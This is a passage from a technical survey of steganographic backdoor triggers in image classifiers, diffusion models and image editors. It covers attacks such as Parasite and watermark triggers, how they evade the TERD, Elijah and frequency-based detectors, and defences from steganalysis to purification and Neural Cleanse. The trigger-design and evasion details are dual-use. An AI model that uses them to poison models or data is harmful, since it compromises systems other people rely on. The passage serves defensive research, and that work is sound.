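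Putting ε<sub>y</sub> in place of ε in the formula for the mean shows how far each step moves:

$$\mu'-\mu=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,(y-x').$$

The fraction is always positive, so every step moves the image away from the visible picture and towards the hidden one. This assumes that the network predicts ε<sub>y</sub> correctly, which requires recovering *y* from a faint pattern under a layer of noise. The algebra does not establish whether a real network can do this.

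To find out, Chen and colleagues generated 20,000 images from the captions of a photograph collection and hid target pictures in some of them. They trained two popular models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Realistic Vision v4.0. The targets were a picture of a hat or simple line drawings of digits, English letters or Chinese characters. In the table, "seen" drawings were in the poisoned training set and "new" ones were not:

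| Hidden target | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Realistic Vision v4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hat | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Digits, seen / new | 99.7% / 98.6% | 99.2% / 98.5% |
| English letters, seen / new | 98.6% / 98.2% | 99.3% / 98.4% |
| Chinese characters, seen / new | 98.1% / 97.6% | 99.5% / 98.1% |

The main success rates, for the hat and the Chinese characters, range from 97.6 to 99.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not say how they decided which outputs counted as successes. They measured quality on clean inputs with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The backdoor changed the FID by at most 1.4 points, from baselines of 51.2 and 45.7.

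A model could produce the hat from memory after detecting any trace of embedding. It could not do that with a new drawing, so in those cases it must have extracted at least the outline from the stego image. This is steganography in the strict sense, with the backdoored generator as the decoder. An attacker can hide a letter and have the model draw it. The paper says attackers can generate "any desired output", but the new targets it tested were all simple drawings like those in training.

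### The settings that Parasite needs

Chen and colleagues judged the trigger's visibility by eye. It was easy to see at λ = 0.25 and nearly impossible to see below 0.1, and they recommend 0.05. At 0.01 the attack broke down and the quality of ordinary images fell sharply, probably because the clean and stego images were almost identical but the model was still being trained to produce different outputs for them.

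A poisoning rate of 5 per cent and a single pass through the training data were enough to implant the backdoor. At 45 per cent, the model's images deteriorated badly, and it sometimes produced no image.

The attack also depends on a setting called strength, which controls how much noise the program adds to the input picture before denoising it. At a strength of 0.2 the hidden target came out clearly. At 0.4 and 0.6 it was recognisable but blended into the background, and above 0.8 it disappeared. Yu and colleagues estimate that the noise has a weight of about 0.98 at step 800 of 1,000, which leaves the picture a weight of only about 0.19. A pattern that was already faint is then very hard to recover. Since the user normally chooses the strength, someone who asks for a large change may never set off the backdoor.

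### How much does 0 per cent detection show?

Chen and colleagues tested Parasite against two defences, Elijah and TERD, which were designed for a different kind of trigger. They report a detection rate of 0 per cent for both.

Earlier attacks on diffusion models, such as BadDiffusion, add a fixed pattern *r* to the random noise from which generation starts. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, describe these attacks with one formula:

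$$x_t=a(x_0,t)\,x_0+b(t)\,\varepsilon+c(t)\,r .$$

The attacker's factor *c*(*t*) grows from 0 to 1 as the noise increases, so the starting noise contains all of *r*. TERD searches for an *r* that fits the suspect model, then measures how far adding it would shift the noise from its normal distribution. TERD correctly classified every backdoored and clean model on the attacks this formula covers.

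*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) also searches for a single pattern added to the starting noise. It then generates a batch of images with that pattern and checks whether they are unusually alike, since the older backdoors usually produce one fixed picture. It distinguished 151 clean models from 296 backdoored ones with close to 100 per cent accuracy.

Parasite puts its trigger in the input picture and does not alter the starting noise. The trigger varies with both the cover and the target, so neither defence has a fixed *r* to find. With custom targets, the outputs differ too. The 0 per cent result therefore shows that Parasite falls outside what these defences cover, as their designs already implied. It gives little indication of how well the trigger would evade a method designed for input pictures.

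The test is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave each defence 50 stego images of each type, with descriptions and the resulting target pictures, and say that both methods need such samples. But An and colleagues state that Elijah finds triggers and detects backdoors without any data, so it is unclear what Elijah did with the images.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its overview of defences, listing TERD under models that generate from noise alone and DADet under models that take an input picture. DADet runs the first two denoising steps several times from different random noise and examines the final picture the model predicts each time. With a clean input, these predictions vary and somewhat resemble the input, but with a triggered one they are nearly the same each time and look quite different from it.

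Yu and colleagues tested DADet on an attack that generates a faint trigger for each image. DADet caught 99 per cent of the triggered images, and 97 to 99 per cent of the images it flagged were triggered. They did not test it on Parasite, where it might need changes to work. In Parasite's setting, the input picture reaches the network only as part of the noisy starting image, and almost nothing of the picture would be left at step 960 of 1,000, the step DADet examines.

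### Watermarks as triggers in an image editor

InstructPix2Pix, the editor in the VINE tests, receives the original picture at every step, together with a request such as "change the church to a mosque". In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in this editor using three existing watermark encoders. Each encoder wrote the same 100-bit string into every poisoned image. Whenever the string was present, the editor was supposed to ignore the request and output one fixed picture.

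They fine-tuned the editor on 10,000 pairs of original and edited images at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, and tested it on another 1,000. An attack counted as successful if the mean squared error between the output and the target picture was below 0.1. The false trigger rate is the share of clean images that also produced the target:

| Encoder | PSNR of stego images | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
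|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 31.9 dB | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| RoSteALS | 28.4 dB | 89.4% | 0.3% |
| VINE | 37.9 dB | 55.2% | 11.4% |

The least visible watermark was by far the worst trigger. But visibility doesn't fully explain the results, because RoSteALS changed the pixels more than StegaStamp and was still a worse trigger.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the editor works. InstructPix2Pix works on an autoencoder's latent code of the picture, not on the pixels themselves. If *E* computes this code, the distance that matters is

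$$\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert_2 ,$$

where *x* is the cover and *x′* the stego image. StegaStamp's distances were the largest of the three. On this account, a good trigger changes the pixels little and the latent code a lot.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three encoders, which differ in many other ways. Training with VINE also used smaller batches, because it needed more memory. A cleaner test would be to vary the strength of a single watermark and check whether success changed with the latent distance.

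In Lu and colleagues' tests, VINE's message nearly always stayed detectable after InstructPix2Pix edited the picture, so the mark evidently survives compression into the latent code. A decoder trained to find it there can do so, but the editor could not reliably learn to find it from this training. A durable watermark is therefore not always easy for another network to learn.

The backdoor had a modest effect on normal editing. Chen and colleagues measured it with CLIP, a model that scores how similar images and texts are. The edited picture's similarity to the original was 0.822 for the released editor, 0.759 with the StegaStamp backdoor, 0.745 with RoSteALS and 0.685 with VINE. The score for whether the edit went in the requested direction barely changed with StegaStamp or RoSteALS.

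### Poisoned data alone is much weaker

The main results depend on a change to the training procedure. InstructPix2Pix normally trains only on the error in its noise predictions. Chen and colleagues added a second penalty, which uses each prediction to estimate the finished picture and compares that with the desired one:

| Training penalty | StegaStamp: success / false triggers | RoSteALS: success / false triggers |
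|---|---|---|
| Noise error only | 62.4% / 11.2% | 34.2% / 30.1% |
| Picture error only | 95.8% / 0.8% | 95.2% / 2.4% |
| Both | 95.6% / 0.0% | 89.4% / 0.3% |

The picture error alone gave the highest success rates but harmed ordinary editing. The first row best approximates what an attacker who only supplied data could expect, since the victim would train normally. With RoSteALS, such a backdoor would hardly be usable, because almost as many clean images as watermarked ones produced the target.

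A higher poisoning rate brought RoSteALS up to StegaStamp's success rate, but it also produced more false triggers.

### What happens when the image changes

Chen and colleagues tested the StegaStamp and RoSteALS backdoors after common changes to the watermarked image:

| Change to the image | Success with StegaStamp | Success with RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Part of the image erased | 92.6% | 90.6% |
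| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Random noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Contrast | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Crop and resize | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

A watermark decoder tolerates image damage because its training includes damaged images. The editor has to learn to recognise the watermark separately, and it can fail on a rotated image even if the decoder would still work. Rotating or blurring an upload would therefore stop most of these attacks, although blurring also spoils the picture.

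No clean image triggered the StegaStamp backdoor before JPEG compression, but 8.3 per cent did afterwards. JPEG artefacts contain no 100-bit string, so the editor seems to respond at least partly to a general kind of texture. The same doubt arose with ISSBA, where the main experiment also used only one string.

Chen and colleagues give some evidence in an appendix that the string matters. They paired different strings with different target pictures in one editor, and the attack's success stayed stable as they added pairs. All the strings came from the same encoder, so the texture common to its outputs could not have determined which picture the editor produced. The attacker still has to fix each pair during training, whereas Parasite can bring out a drawing that was not included in training.

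### Triggers that protect pictures and models

Chen and colleagues also present their method as a protection against image manipulation. A photographer could watermark a picture before posting it, and an editor with the backdoor would then return a preset picture instead of a manipulated version of the original.

A trigger can also serve as evidence that someone trained a model on a particular dataset. The owner adds the trigger to part of the data before publishing it and later checks whether the trigger makes a suspect model produce the planted answer. This works only if the trigger almost never produces that answer in models trained without the data. ISSBA's clean classifiers met this condition.

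*GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) developed the idea of blocking edits for Stable Diffusion 2.1. An earlier approach adds a calculated disturbance to each picture to disrupt editing, but simple processing such as compression often removes it. GuardDoor instead needs the cooperation of the editor's provider, which passes the owner's picture once through the model's autoencoder and uses the small reconstruction errors as the trigger. These errors carry no message, so this is steganography only in the loose sense, as with the denoising-autoencoder attack on classifiers.

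The company then fine-tunes the editor's image encoder *f*. With *g* for the decoder, *h* for the original autoencoder and *x*<sub>tar</sub> for a black image, the loss is

$$\lVert g(f(x))-x\rVert_2+0.5\,\lVert f(h(x))-f(x_{\mathrm{tar}})\rVert_2 .$$

The first term keeps ordinary pictures editable, and the second makes the encoder treat a protected picture as a black one. Zeng and colleagues compared GuardDoor with two of the older methods on 400 photographs of faces and works of art. GPT-4o rated the protection from 0 to 10, with higher scores for edits that were poorer and less like those of the unprotected picture:

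| Processing before the edit | PhotoGuard | EditShield | GuardDoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| JPEG compression | 4.5 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| DiffPure (noise added, then removed) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| IMPRESS (removal of protective disturbances) | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.2 |

GuardDoor took 0.031 seconds to protect an image, compared with 1.7 seconds for EditShield and 11.8 for PhotoGuard. All three had similar PSNR (27.5 to 27.7 dB), but GuardDoor's images were much closer to the originals by LPIPS.

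GuardDoor protects pictures only from editors whose providers take part. It also suits an online service better than a downloadable model, because it alters only the image encoder, and someone running the model at home could put the public original back. The editor might also block pictures that nobody had asked to protect, because every picture that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates comes out of the same autoencoder's decoder and may carry similar traces.

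*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual backdoor to protect the model rather than the picture. Its models deblur, enlarge or fill in images only when the input carries a hidden signature from the model's owner. Any other input produces a picture with a warning text. On photographs of faces, at most 0.06 per cent of unsigned inputs produced a proper result, and the model wrongly rejected at most 0.25 per cent of signed ones. Signed images lost some quality, with PSNR on one model falling from 32.4 to 32.1 dB for enlargement and from 44.0 to 36.6 dB for deblurring.

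The paper also compares a fixed signature with one that a network generates separately for each image. Qin and colleagues assume that a thief has stolen the whole model but cannot reach the owner's signature service. The thief searches for a single pattern that makes the model work when added to any image, much as Elijah searches for an attacker's trigger. This is the share of images that the thief could then process successfully:

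| Task | Fixed signature | Signature for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 98.52% | 0% |
| Filling in missing parts | 69.16% | 0% |
| Deblurring | 99.97% | 0.04% |

A fixed trigger thus gave almost no protection once someone had the model's weights, whereas no single pattern could replace the image-specific triggers. But the thief in this test looked only for one universal pattern. Training a second network to imitate the owner's signatures would be a stronger attack, particularly if the thief also had some signed images.

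Even the failed search weakened the lock. For enlargement with image-specific signatures, it raised the output's PSNR against the correct picture from 5.9 dB, the value for the warning image, to 18.3 dB. The results were still poor, but the model no longer simply returned the warning image.

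## Detecting or destroying the hidden trigger in the image

Sometimes a defender has only images to work with, such as a downloaded training set or a stream of uploads to a model that someone else trained. The defender can look for traces of a trigger and discard the suspicious images, or process every image so that a trigger no longer works.

### Counting neighbouring values

LSB replacement, which writes a message over the last binary digit (bit) of each colour value, leaves a mark in an image's statistics. Overwriting the last bit of 138 or 139 gives one of those same two numbers, so a value can move only within its pair. If the message bits are random, about half the values in each pair end up even and half odd, whatever the split was before. Unaltered photographs rarely have such balanced counts.

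Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, based a statistical test on these pairs. Suppose part of an image contains 460 colour values that fall into four pairs. The counts below are invented, and the score for each pair is the squared difference between its two counts divided by their sum:

| Pair of values | Counts before embedding | Score | Counts after embedding | Score |
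|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 101 | 60 and 40 | 4.00 | 54 and 46 | 0.64 |
| 102 and 103 | 44 and 76 | 8.53 | 55 and 65 | 0.83 |
| 104 and 105 | 90 and 70 | 2.50 | 86 and 74 | 0.90 |
| 106 and 107 | 50 and 30 | 5.00 | 36 and 44 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 20.03 | | 3.17 |

With *a* and *b* for the two counts in a pair, the total is a chi-square statistic:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

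When random bits fill the image, this total averages about 1 per pair, or 4 here. Chance would then give a total of at least 3.17 about 53 per cent of the time, but at least 20.03 only about once in 2,000 times. A low total, like that of the second set of counts, is therefore a warning sign of random embedding, while the first set's total is too high to fit it.

The test works best when the defender knows where the message is, for instance when it runs in order from the top of the image. If the message occupies a random tenth of the values, nine tenths of the original imbalance remains and the test usually misses it. Westfeld's *Detecting Low Embedding Rates* improved the test by combining categories of values, and could detect messages of about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images.

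The "Apple" trigger writes almost four bits per pixel into a CIFAR-10 image, but those bits are not random. Only 16 of the 40 bits in "Apple" are 1s, so the string pushes every pair towards a 60 to 40 split, and a test for an even split could miss the trigger. The defender would do better to look for the same uneven split in every pair or to read the lowest bits as text. The first of every eight bits in ASCII is always 0, which is easy to spot. Encrypting the text would defeat both checks, but it would also make the bits look random, which the chi-square test detects.

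### Residuals and neural detectors

Most newer embedding methods do not even out the counts within pairs of values, so detectors look for disturbances in the image's fine noise. They predict each pixel from its neighbours and subtract the prediction from the actual value to get a residual. If three pixels in a row are 120, 122 and 124, the average of the outer two predicts 122 for the middle one, so its residual is 0. If embedding raises the middle pixel to 123, the residual becomes 1. The subtraction removes most of the picture but keeps this one-level change.

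Older detectors collect hand-chosen statistics of such residuals and pass them to an ordinary classifier. Neural detectors learn which features to use, often from residuals computed by a first layer of filters, as in Pibre and colleagues' network.

*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on twelve methods of hiding pictures or text in images. It scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of stego images that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and flagging images at random would score 0.5 because half the test images were stego images.

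When the training and test images came from the same embedding method, the best detectors were nearly perfect. On one of the two image collections, a neural detector called SiaStegNet averaged 0.997 for hidden pictures and 0.969 for hidden text, while a detector using hand-chosen statistics averaged 0.796 and 0.581. SiaStegNet scored 0.999 even on DeepMIH, which changed the images only faintly (its stego images had a PSNR of 44.1 dB).

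The same detectors often failed on methods they had not seen in training:

| Detector | Trained on | Same method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | StegFormer (pictures) | 0.98 | Baluja's networks 0.01, DeepMIH 0.06, CRoSS 0.01 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN (text) | 0.98 | CLPSTNet 0.03, FNNS 0.00, RoSteALS 0.00, SteganoGAN 0.00 |

A score near zero means that the detector passes almost every stego image as clean. StegNet missed CRoSS even though CRoSS changes a picture so much that its PSNR is below 20 dB. Changing the image collection could lower scores just as much. StegNet's score on Baluja's method fell from 0.99 on one collection to 0.03 on the other.

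Such a detector learns the marks that particular encoders leave on particular kinds of photograph, not a general sign of hidden data. The steganalysis software tested on HiDDeN had the same weakness, even when the encoders had the same design. A defender who trains a detector on a public copy of StegaStamp may therefore miss triggers from an attacker's own version.

Examples of the attacker's work would help train a detector. *StegGNN* (2026) tests its hiding method against SRNet, another neural detector. SRNet needed at least 100 training pairs of cover and stego images to exceed 95 per cent accuracy. Someone screening a dataset rarely has such pairs. But if the attacker adds poisoned copies and leaves the originals in the set, as in BadNets, a search for near-identical images with different labels could find the pairs.

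Attackers can also adapt their changes to evade steganalysis. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) reports this for adversarial images, which contain small calculated changes that mislead a model that has no backdoor. SRNet detected 93.3 per cent of images made with a standard method, but only 20.7 per cent when a steganographic method chose where to put the changes. The steganographic images misled the model just as often, but their total distortion was almost three times as large. The detectors had not been trained on these images, so retraining might partly restore the detection rate.

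The hard part of building a detector is getting training examples that resemble the attack. Computing time is a minor obstacle. Sun and colleagues' detectors trained in half an hour or less and took about 1.4 milliseconds per image to run, so a single detector could screen 100,000 images in under three minutes.

### High-frequency traces

Photographs contain little high-frequency detail, so a trigger that adds some can be detected from the image's frequencies even if nobody can see it. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), Zeng, Park and colleagues compared the DCT coefficients of clean images with those of images carrying eight kinds of trigger, and found that all eight left strong high-frequency traces. A pasted patch has sharp edges, and blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Optimised noise consists largely of high frequencies,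 and image generators leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge their feature maps.

They trained a classifier to recognise these traces without showing it any of the eight triggers. Half of its training images were clean. They altered each of the others in one of five random ways, by adding a white block, a coloured block, noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another picture. The classifier took each image's DCT coefficients as input instead of its pixels.

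On average it caught 98.5 per cent of triggered images. The paper reports overall accuracy on test sets that were half clean, which makes it possible to work out how often the detector flagged clean images:

| Dataset | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 92.6–100% | 12.1% |
| PubFig (faces) | 96.9–100% | 1.4% (12.1% in one test) |

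Without the transform, a detector trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images caught only 1.38 per cent of those with the BadNets patch.

Like the steganalysis detectors, this one did poorly on unfamiliar photographs, but it made the opposite error. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs, it caught at least 96 per cent of triggered images but also flagged about 63 per cent of clean ones. Further training on 100 clean traffic signs and altered copies of them cut false alarms to about 17 per cent for most triggers, but it also reduced detection of the blended trigger from 96.18 to 45.67 per cent.

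None of the eight triggers hides a readable message like Li, Xue and colleagues' "Apple" string. The two faintest were optimised noise of the kind in their second attack. The string may be harder to find this way because it changes the image much less than ISSBA does. The DCT preserves the total squared change, so the string adds an average of only about 1.3 to the squared value of each coefficient in a CIFAR-10 image, while ISSBA adds about 120.

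### Smoother triggers

Zeng, Park and colleagues also designed a trigger without high-frequency traces. They calculated noise that pushed images towards a target class, and filtered out its high frequencies after every update. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the smooth trigger succeeded on 97.25 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50 to 84.54 per cent. Triggers made only by filtering random patches and ordinary pictures had an average success rate of 75.54 per cent and a clean accuracy of 76.29 per cent.

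After further training on 20,000 images, half with the smooth trigger, the detector reached 82.49 per cent accuracy on that trigger and caught 89.37 per cent of images with other filtered triggers it had not seen. Rejecting the inputs it flagged reduced the smooth trigger's success rate to 19.72 per cent. Also using it to clean the training set reduced the rate to 18.03 per cent. Training on the simpler filtered triggers did not generalise in this way.

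In the more recent *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) trained a frequency detector of the same type and tested it on six attacks. These included ISSBA, whose trigger does contain a readable string; BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image; and WaNet, which warps the whole frame slightly. The paper's own attack moves a small share of the frequency coefficients, typically 1 to 5 per cent, towards values taken from features that a clean model relies on, then limits the change to each pixel.

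| Images | Flagged on GTSRB | Flagged on Animal10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.08% |
| ISSBA | 100% | 99.16% |
| FIBA | 99.98% | 98.76% |
| BppAttack | 98.87% | 99.44% |
| WaNet | 6.11% | 4.36% |
| 3S-Attack | 1.46% | 0.98% |
| Clean | 1.46% | 0% |

On traffic signs, the detector flagged 3S-Attack's images no more often than clean ones. The attack still succeeded on 94.12 per cent of them.

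ISSBA was easily detected on traffic signs partly because its trigger was strong. Its PSNR there was only 19.0 dB, compared with 27.2 dB in the original ISSBA paper. On Animal10, however, ISSBA's PSNR was only 3 dB lower than WaNet's (26.6 against 29.6 dB), yet its detection rate was 99.16 per cent, against 4.36 per cent for WaNet. The kind of change therefore matters as well as its size. WaNet's warping moves existing detail around, adds little new high-frequency content, and resembles none of the alterations such detectors usually train on.

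*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes a trigger made by compression. Some image formats can store certain regions in more detail than others. The attacker compresses each poisoned image with a checkerboard of finer and coarser regions, and compresses clean images evenly. The poisoned image contains no message and has a PSNR of 37.4 dB.

A simple detector trained on the images' Fourier amplitudes identified a coarse 2 by 2 checkerboard with 86.9 per cent accuracy and an 8 by 8 one with 71.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The detector trained on the 8 by 8 pattern was 60.5 per cent accurate on the 2 by 2 pattern and 52.5 per cent on a different frequency trigger. A more powerful detector might do better, but this one, like the steganalysis networks, worked poorly on patterns that were not in its training data.

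### Why compression erases text in the lowest bits

A defender who cannot find the trigger can still try to destroy it. Take an 8 by 8 block in which every value is 138, and write a 1 into the last bit of one of them, making it 139. JPEG first subtracts 128 from each value, leaving 63 tens and one eleven. The flat-tone coefficient is the sum of these divided by 8:

$$\frac{63\times10+11}{8}=80.125 .$$

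The single changed pixel adds at most 0.25 to any other coefficient. Even with the smallest possible step, 1, JPEG rounds one coefficient to 80 and the rest to 0. Every pixel in the decompressed block is then 138, which changes the message bit from 1 to 0.

If random message bits fill the block, they change a typical coefficient by about 0.7, so a common JPEG quantization step such as 10 still removes nearly all of these changes. A defender can also erase the low bits directly by setting the last two bits of every value to zero. This turns 139 into 136, for example, and removes the whole "Apple" string from a CIFAR-10 image. The processed image has a PSNR of about 43 dB, so a classifier should lose little accuracy.

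An encoder trained with simulated compression makes larger and broader changes. For example, brightening the whole block by ten levels would raise the flat-tone coefficient by 80, which is too much for rounding to remove.

Sun and colleagues measured how well hidden messages survive ordinary image processing. Three of their five text methods could recover complete sentences from untouched images, but none recovered any after JPEG compression, after the image was shrunk to 75 per cent and enlarged again, or after chroma subsampling, which stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Chroma subsampling destroyed the text even at JPEG's highest quality setting.

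Sun and colleagues also uploaded ten images with hidden pictures to each of X, Instagram and Facebook. They could recover the pictures from X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression destroyed them. They then estimated Facebook's settings and added them to the encoder's training, which raised the PSNR of the recovered pictures from 9.8 to 20.9 dB and made them recognisable, though still poor copies.

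### What processing does to triggers

A backdoored model may respond to traces of embedding that remain after the message becomes unreadable, so a defender needs to measure attack success directly. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* tests the situation in which all images, clean and poisoned, go through compression before training and again at test time. These are results for one common classifier on CIFAR-10 with a neural compression method:

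| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Success with ordinary compression | Success when the attacker directs the compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.57% | – | – |
| FTrojan | 92.21% | 12.53% | 94.91% |
| BppAttack | 88.03% | 44.17% | 96.23% |
| WaNet | 84.72% | 77.58% | 98.43% |

FTrojan almost always succeeds on uncompressed images, but ordinary compression reduced its success rate nearly to chance. The success rates in the last column come from an attacker who compresses the files and uses extra storage for the details that carry the trigger. But when the defender compressed the traffic-sign images again at JPEG quality 75, FTrojan's success rate fell to 17.87 per cent.

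The checkerboard trigger survived recompression much better. It succeeded on 88.87 to 95.65 per cent of signs recompressed at quality 75, depending on the pattern, and on 73.27 to 79.59 per cent at quality 50. After a light blur, the attack's success rate was 98.72 per cent and the model's clean accuracy was 91.62 per cent. Faint random noise reduced clean accuracy to 86.86 per cent but left the attack's success rate at 100 per cent.

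An attacker who controls training can also make the backdoor survive compression. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares three triggers. After JPEG compression, ordinary backdoors using these triggers succeeded on 6.63, 85.58 and 54.73 per cent of images. Training the network to respond similarly to compressed and uncompressed versions of triggered images raised these rates to 98.77, 99.39 and 99.68 per cent.

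No single operation works against every trigger. JPEG compression stopped Marksman but not Imperio or IAG. Rotation was far more effective than compression in Chen and colleagues' image editor.

### Purification with generative models

A more elaborate defence uses a generative model to rebuild the image. Usually, a diffusion model adds noise to obscure the trigger, then removes the noise while filling in plausible detail.

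Burying a trigger takes more noise than one might expect. By the square-root rule for the "Apple" string, a fixed pattern that changes each of *n* values by about δ levels stands out from noise of σ levels by a factor of

$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise of 50 levels makes the picture very grainy. A one-level pattern then stands out by a factor of only 1.1 and is effectively gone, while a ten-level pattern still stands out by a factor of 11. Removing the noise may remove the pattern too, but the more noise the defender adds, the more of the real picture the denoising model has to fill in.

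In the VINE tests, too, StegaStamp's strong mark usually survived this kind of purification, while TrustMark's much fainter mark rarely did. ISSBA uses StegaStamp's encoder design, so ISSBA's hidden string might well survive it too.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) gives direct measurements for another faint trigger. The defence was DataElixir, which combines diffusion with a check of the image's label:

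| Dataset | Success before purification | Success after purification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.27% | 78.28% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| CelebA (faces) | 97.56% | 81.50% |

Purification lowered success by 16 to 21 percentage points, which leaves a usable backdoor.

Other methods are designed to limit the damage to clean images. *SemPurify* (2026) compares several of them. ShrinkPad resizes the picture and pads its edges. BDMAE looks for suspicious regions and fills them in, ZIP uses diffusion to restore what an earlier step removed, and SampDetox combines weak and strong noise. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes a staged defence that also ends by adding and removing noise.

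*SemPurify* reports clean accuracy, attack success rate, and the share of purified triggered images that the model classifies correctly. The last measure is useful because a purifier that ruined every image would also lower the attack success rate.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, alter only part of the image. Their method, TRIM, works as follows:

1. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions, and TRIM sets aside the largest ones, which probably show the main object or the background.
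2. TRIM removes one remaining region at a time, fills the gap with plausible content and runs the result through the classifier.
3. If the answer changes, TRIM marks that region as suspicious.
4. It fills in all the marked regions of the original image and accepts the classifier's new answer.

TRIM also stores descriptions of regions it has checked, so that it can recognise them in later images without checking them again. It needs no clean data and no access to the model's weights. It reduced the attack success rate to as low as 1.16 per cent, and clean accuracy was as high as 87.87 per cent.

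The tests included blended triggers as well as patches, but a message spread over the whole picture is a harder case. Removing one small region would leave most of the message in place, so the classifier's output might not change, and TRIM would then have no basis for marking anything.

### When most alarms are false

A detector's accuracy can give a misleading idea of its usefulness, because poisoned images are rare. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 images contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean images:

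| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

More than half of the flagged images are clean. At the frequency detector's 12.1 per cent false-alarm rate on traffic signs, the flagged images would include about 12,000 clean ones and at most 1,000 poisoned ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem when hidden messages are rare. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) analysed two million pictures from eBay auctions and found no hidden messages. A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 20,000 of those pictures even if none contained a message. Provos and Honeyman therefore added a second step that guessed passwords from a dictionary to try to confirm that a message was there. A defender against backdoors can confirm some cases more easily by checking whether a flagged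 image has the wrong label, but this does not help with clean-label attacks.

### Screening a training set and screening inputs

The result in the table is quite good for someone screening a training set. Discarding everything the detector flags removes 1 per cent of the clean images and cuts the poisoning rate from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. The 50 poisoned images that remain may be too few for the model to learn the trigger. The "Apple" attack on CIFAR-10, for example, used a poisoning rate about eight times as high.

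The defender also has time to compare images with one another. Suppose that attack adds 200 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. Wherever the string has a 1, all 200 have a 1 in the lowest bit, compared with about half of the clean images. The share of 1s at that position rises from 50 to 51.9 per cent, nearly three times the typical random variation in a class of that size. This could be chance at one position, but the same test over all 3,072 positions in the bit plane would leave little doubt. Pooling images this way would not expose ISSBA, because its pixel changes differ from image to image.

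A deployed model receives inputs one at a time and without labels, and each missed trigger can be a successful attack. If ten of a million uploads carry a trigger, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate that catches nine or ten of them would also flag about 10,000 clean images. An operator could hardly reject that many users or check every case by hand. Abbasi and colleagues note that such defences also slow the system down, and they recommend reporting the delay, false-alarm rate and detection rate together. Someone who downloads a finished model still has to rely on screening inputs, because the training images are usually not available.

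The effect of compression and purification also depends on which images are processed. If the defender processes only the inputs to the deployed model, the trigger that reaches the model differs from the one it learned. If the training images go through the same processing, the model can learn whatever part of the trigger survives, as happened with WaNet and the checkerboard.

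## Detecting and repairing a model that has learned a hidden trigger

A defender who cannot find or destroy the trigger in the image can look for the backdoor in the model. It may show in the model's outputs on test images, in its weights, or in the features it computes between input and output. Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning and spectral signatures date from 2018 and 2019, and later work has followed their approaches. According to *SoK*, the 2025 evaluation of backdoor defences, STRIP and fine-pruning are still the second and third most popular baselines for testing new defences.

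### Four standard defences

Neural Cleanse takes a finished model and a small set of clean images. For each class *t*, it searches for one mask *m* and one pattern *p* that together push every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_x \mathrm{CE}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The mask gives each pixel a weight from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). CE is the cross-entropy penalty for wrong answers, and the last term keeps the mask small. Wu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* that the method assumes a trigger gives the model a shortcut from every other class to the target. The target class should therefore need a much smaller mask than the other classes.

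To decide what counts as "much smaller", the defender compares each mask's size *s* with the median size:

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{median distance from the median}}.$$

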